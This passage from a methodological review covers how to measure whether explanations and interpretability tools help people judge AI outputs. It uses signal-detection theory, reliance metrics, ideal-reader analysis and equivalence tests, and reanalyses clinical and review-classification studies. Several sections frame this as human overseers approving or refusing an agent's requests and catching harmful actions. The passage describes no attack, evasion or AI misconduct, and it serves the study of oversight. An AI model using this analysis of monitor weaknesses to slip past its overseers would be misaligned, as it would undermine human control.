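| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The false-acceptance rates here follow from the paper's figures for recall and accuracy. The paper also prints these rates directly, with differences of about a point. Its directly printed rates give a *d′* of 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for arguments on both sides.)

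By this analysis, people discriminated about equally well with traces and with arguments on both sides, although Palod and colleagues concluded that only the two-sided arguments improve discrimination. The main difference was that people who saw traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong. If they had used the same threshold as people who saw both sides, they would have accepted about 68% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, almost exactly the rates of the two-sided group.

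The paper's own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also fits this reading. It was 41.9% with traces, 40.9% with arguments on both sides and 47.3% with the answer alone. So traces lowered false trust compared with no explanation, although the paper's text describes them as raising it.

The original conclusion still has some merit. People at work may not adjust their thresholds, and a company that worries mainly about wrong approvals would prefer a display where people accept 47% of wrong answers over one where they accept 55%.

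Any of these differences could be due to chance, even the difference in threshold between traces and two-sided arguments, because each group made only about 100 judgements on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in *d′* over the answer alone would run from about −0.1 to 0.9 for traces and −0.2 to 0.9 for two-sided arguments. Judgements by the same person are probably not independent, which would make the intervals wider.

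### Calculating discrimination in a trial

With only four right answers per person, some people will accept all of them, and z(100%) is infinite. Pooling everyone's decisions, as the table does, avoids this problem but understates *d′* if people have different thresholds. A regression on the individual decisions works better:

P(accept) = Φ(*a* + *b* × right + *e* × explanation + *g* × right × explanation)

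Here "right" is 1 when the AI is right and 0 when it is wrong, "explanation" is 1 for people who have one, and Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. *b* is *d′* without explanations, and *g* is how much explanations add to it. Researchers can let the other terms vary from person to person and case to case.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar test. Explanations had raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the equivalent of *g* was 0.143 with a standard error of 0.165, which is consistent with either no improvement or a modest one in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The researchers therefore warn against reading the gain as evidence of better discrimination.

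The threshold has a best value, which depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If *w* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, and a wrong acceptance does *L* times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection, then

best *c* = ln[*wL* / (1 − *w*)] / *d′*

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were wrong, and accepting a wrong answer was as bad as rejecting a right one, so the best threshold was 0. All five groups accepted answers too readily.

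The formula also shows how little a weak judge can contribute. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are harmful, and approving a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. An overseer with a *d′* of 0.58 should then refuse more than 99% of all requests, because harmless and harmful requests look so similar to them. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the same overseer should approve everything. With a *d′* of 2 and the 100-to-1 weighting, an overseer could approve 57% of harmless requests and only 3% of harmful ones. If a tool only shifts the threshold, a company could get the same effect more cheaply by instructing overseers to be stricter or more lenient.

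### Measuring reliance from first and final answers

If people answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards, researchers can use the two measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

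Unlike the hit rate, relative AI reliance leaves out cases in which the person already had the right answer, so nobody gets credit for agreeing with the AI by coincidence. But each measure uses only a fraction of the data. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, only 16 cases in 100 count towards each measure.

Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with similar examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature attributions. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Someone who reported only the first result could present examples as a success.

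*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises researchers for often treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing. Relying more on an AI improves a person's decisions only if the extra reliance is mostly on correct advice.

### What an ideal reader could have gained

These measures show how much people gained from an explanation, but not how much they could have gained. Jessica Hullman's research group estimates the possible gain by imagining an ideal reader who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each true answer, and who always makes the best choice that knowledge allows. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), this reader combines a person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. Researchers can then compare real people's performance with the best that is possible using the same information.

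*Explanations are a Means to an End* extends the method to explanations by comparing an ideal reader's accuracy with different amounts of information. Suppose half of an agent's requests are harmful:

| What the ideal reader knows | Accuracy (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Only that half of the requests are harmful | 50% |
| The decisions people make without explanations | 70% |
| Those decisions and the explanations | 71% |
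| Everything in the case | 90% |

The explanations themselves add one point to what people already know. They might still help people notice more in the case, where another 19 points are available, but only by directing attention rather than supplying an answer. Explanations that add so little need to be replaced with different ones. If the third figure were 85% and people with explanations still scored only 71%, people would be failing to use information the explanations contain, and the remedy would be training or a clearer display.

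The paper also proves that an explanation gives no benefit to an ideal reader who has the whole case and the AI's output, if a program produced it from those two things alone. Anyone who expects such explanations to help people is therefore assuming that people miss something in the case or the output. The proof doesn't cover an auditor judging the model itself, because readings of the model's activations can contain information about the model that isn't in the conversation.

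### Two old studies, reanalysed

The group applied this method to two earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues that used positive and negative reviews of books and beer. The explanations added almost nothing to what an ideal reader could learn from people's unaided decisions, apart from one type of explanation for book reviews. Consistent with this, people's accuracy changed by 0 to 1 percentage point with explanations of book reviews and by −2 to 0 points with explanations of beer reviews. According to the reanalysis, researchers could have predicted this failure before running the experiment.

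In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Heat maps that highlighted important words raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so most of the benefit of the real heat maps may have come from something else, perhaps because any highlighting made people read more closely. Drug trials use placebos to deal with this problem, and a trial of an interpretability tool could do the same by giving a third group explanations that belong to other cases.

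A third analysis tested explanations from a sparse autoencoder. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a person, had to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Three entries from the autoencoder's dictionary gave an ideal reader nearly all the available information, but Qwen's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three entries and 4 points with five. The explanations contained useful information and Qwen extracted little of it, the opposite of what happened with the book and beer reviews.

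The method has practical limits. Every long text is unique, so an ideal reader who had memorised the texts in a study would score 100% on them without learning anything general. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the reader on cases it has not seen, but that takes many more cases than the 40 or 50 in a typical experiment. People may also know things that nobody recorded. Most teams can still run a simpler version. They can first test a small group without explanations, see which mistakes people make, and check whether the explanations contain information relevant to those mistakes.

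### Why a study may find nothing

A null result has no statistically clear difference between the groups. It can mean that explanations don't help, but there are several other possibilities, which are worth considering in the order in which a tool can fail.

The first thing to check is whether people used the tool. Kouri and colleagues pooled 55 studies of clinical decision support that clinicians were free to ignore. Clinicians used it in 34.2% of the cases where they could have (interval 23.2% to 47.1%), and about a third of them never used it. Actual use may be even lower, because only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported it, and researchers are probably more likely to report use when it is high. Two steps outside the software itself were associated with higher use. One was checking beforehand that the patient data behind the advice were available and accurate, and the other was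 planning for other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a drug.

Low use dilutes a tool's average effect. Suppose overseers open the explanation for 34% of requests and the tool raises the overall catch rate by three percentage points. If an unopened explanation changes nothing, the tool raises the catch rate by about nine points on the requests where they open it. A company would gain three points by introducing the tool as it is, and might gain about nine by getting people to use it. Researchers should calculate the larger figure by dividing the overall effect by the share of requests where the explanation was opened. They should not compare overseers who opened explanations with those who did not, because those who opened them may be more careful anyway.

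If people did use the tool, it may have given them no new information, as with the book and beer reviews. Most of the natural-language autoencoder's clues in the prompt-editing experiment also added nothing new.

The outcome being measured also needs room to improve. If one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, an overseer who approves every action is right 99.99% of the time, and no tool can visibly improve that average. The share of harmful actions caught has plenty of room to improve, since this overseer catches none. The baseline can also be too low, as when people without explanations do worse than they would by always giving the most common correct answer. A tool can then produce a large gain just by making that answer easier to guess, and researchers could have achieved the same gain by telling people how often each answer is correct.

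Opposing effects may have cancelled out. Usually this happens because the tool improves decisions when the AI's output is right and worsens them when it is wrong, which an analysis of *d′* and the threshold will reveal. A tool could also help beginners and hinder experts. To test for this, researchers need to name the groups in advance, because anyone who tries ten ways of dividing the participants after a null result will often find a group that the tool seems to help. They also need a much larger study. If half the participants are beginners, detecting a difference between the two groups' benefits takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall benefit of the same size.

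It is worth asking whether the study ruled out a useful effect only after these checks, because most failures in running a study push the measured difference towards zero. If participants never open the explanations, even a very large trial will produce a precise estimate of little or no difference between the groups.

### Ruling out a worthwhile effect

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) concludes that heat maps did not reduce the harm from biased AI ratings. But the interval for the benefit of heat maps ran from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and a gain of 7.2 points would restore almost two-thirds of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of those ratings. Any hospital would want that gain, so the data don't justify concluding that heat maps don't help at all.

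For the studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, the interval for the average benefit of explanations was −0.04 to 0.14 standard deviations. This result and Jabbour and colleagues' are both null in the usual sense, because their intervals include zero. But Haag's interval excludes an average effect of 0.2, conventionally called small, so it is good evidence against a benefit that large from a typical explanation.

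Equivalence testing turns this comparison into a formal procedure. Before the study, researchers choose a margin Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. They then test two claims, that the true effect is Δ or more and that it is −Δ or less. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. (It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.)

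The 90% interval for Haag's low-risk studies is roughly −0.03 to 0.13, so the result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 but fails one with a margin of 0.1. The interval for Jabbour and colleagues' trial is roughly −2 to 6 percentage points. It includes zero and extends beyond a margin of three points, so the trial shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

A result can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. The 95% interval for all of Haag's studies combined is 0.01 to 0.16, which excludes both zero and 0.2.

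If the only question is whether a tool is worth buying, researchers can test just whether the improvement is smaller than the buyer needs. A company that needs its catch rate to rise by six percentage points could reject the tool if a study estimated a rise of one point, with an interval from −2 to 4, because the whole interval is below six. The MASAI breast-screening trial used the opposite one-sided test, for non-inferiority, to show that AI did not make screening much worse.

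Researchers must fix the equivalence margin before they see the data, because any two displays count as equivalent if the margin is generous enough. A stricter margin requires a larger trial. If explanations truly have no effect, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,700 with a margin of 0.1.

Haag's result is also only an average across many different explanations. With an I² of 50% across all the studies, a particular tool could still do considerably better or worse than 0.2. The result is a reason to demand evidence for a new tool, but it can't show whether that tool works without testing it.

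### Checking positive results just as hard

Researchers tend to look for flaws in a study that found no benefit and to accept one that found a benefit, but both need the same scrutiny.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better positive results. In the study, 76 dermatologists judged whether each of 16 skin images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI suggested a diagnosis, and in the second round it also marked the relevant areas of skin and named the features it had found there. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the dermatologists identified correctly, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added (*p* = 0.013).

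Each doctor judged 16 images, so an improvement of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an extra correct answer per doctor. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers report an effect size of 0.29, which they calculated by dividing the improvement by the standard deviation of the doctors' changes. Haag divides by the standard deviation of people's scores instead, which would make the effect about 0.24, still well above Haag's average.

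The order of the rounds is a more serious problem. Every dermatologist first judged 16 images with the AI but no explanations, then judged the same images in the same sequence with explanations at least two weeks later. Nobody did the second round without explanations, so the doctors may have improved because they had practised the task, got used to the software or paid more attention the second time. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, and cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before. That evidence addresses memory, but doctors can benefit from practice even if they don't remember the images.

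The doctors may also have followed the AI more. In the decisions with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with it 109 times out of 753 in the first round and 95 times in the second. The AI was right on about 86% of images in the researchers' internal test, so agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy even if the doctors had learned nothing from the explanations. The paper doesn't report the doctors' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong suggestions, though those figures would help to settle this.

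The 25 dermatologists who took part on site improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the overall result, because the gain of 2.3 points is close to the 3.2 points among those who took part online, and 25 people are too few to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. The dermatologists' results are encouraging, and a trial that randomised the order could confirm them.

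The same caution applies to *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with a less certain result. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The researchers measured how far each choice was from the dose a panel of three specialists had agreed on.

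| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The paper reports that its explainable system improved accuracy. The fall from 1.14 to 0.89 is statistically clear, but it includes any effect of the recommended dose as well as the explanation. The fall relevant to explanations, from 1.01 to 0.89, could be due to chance. It is also almost the same size as the fall in the previous round, as steady practice would produce. But eight clinicians are too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

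He and colleagues added a useful check by replacing the real explanations in ten cases with scrambled ones that made no medical sense, without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations, unlike the people who improved with random highlights on hotel reviews. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the drop may only mean that the scrambled explanations made the doctors less confident. Reporting the dose errors separately would show whether they also chose worse doses.
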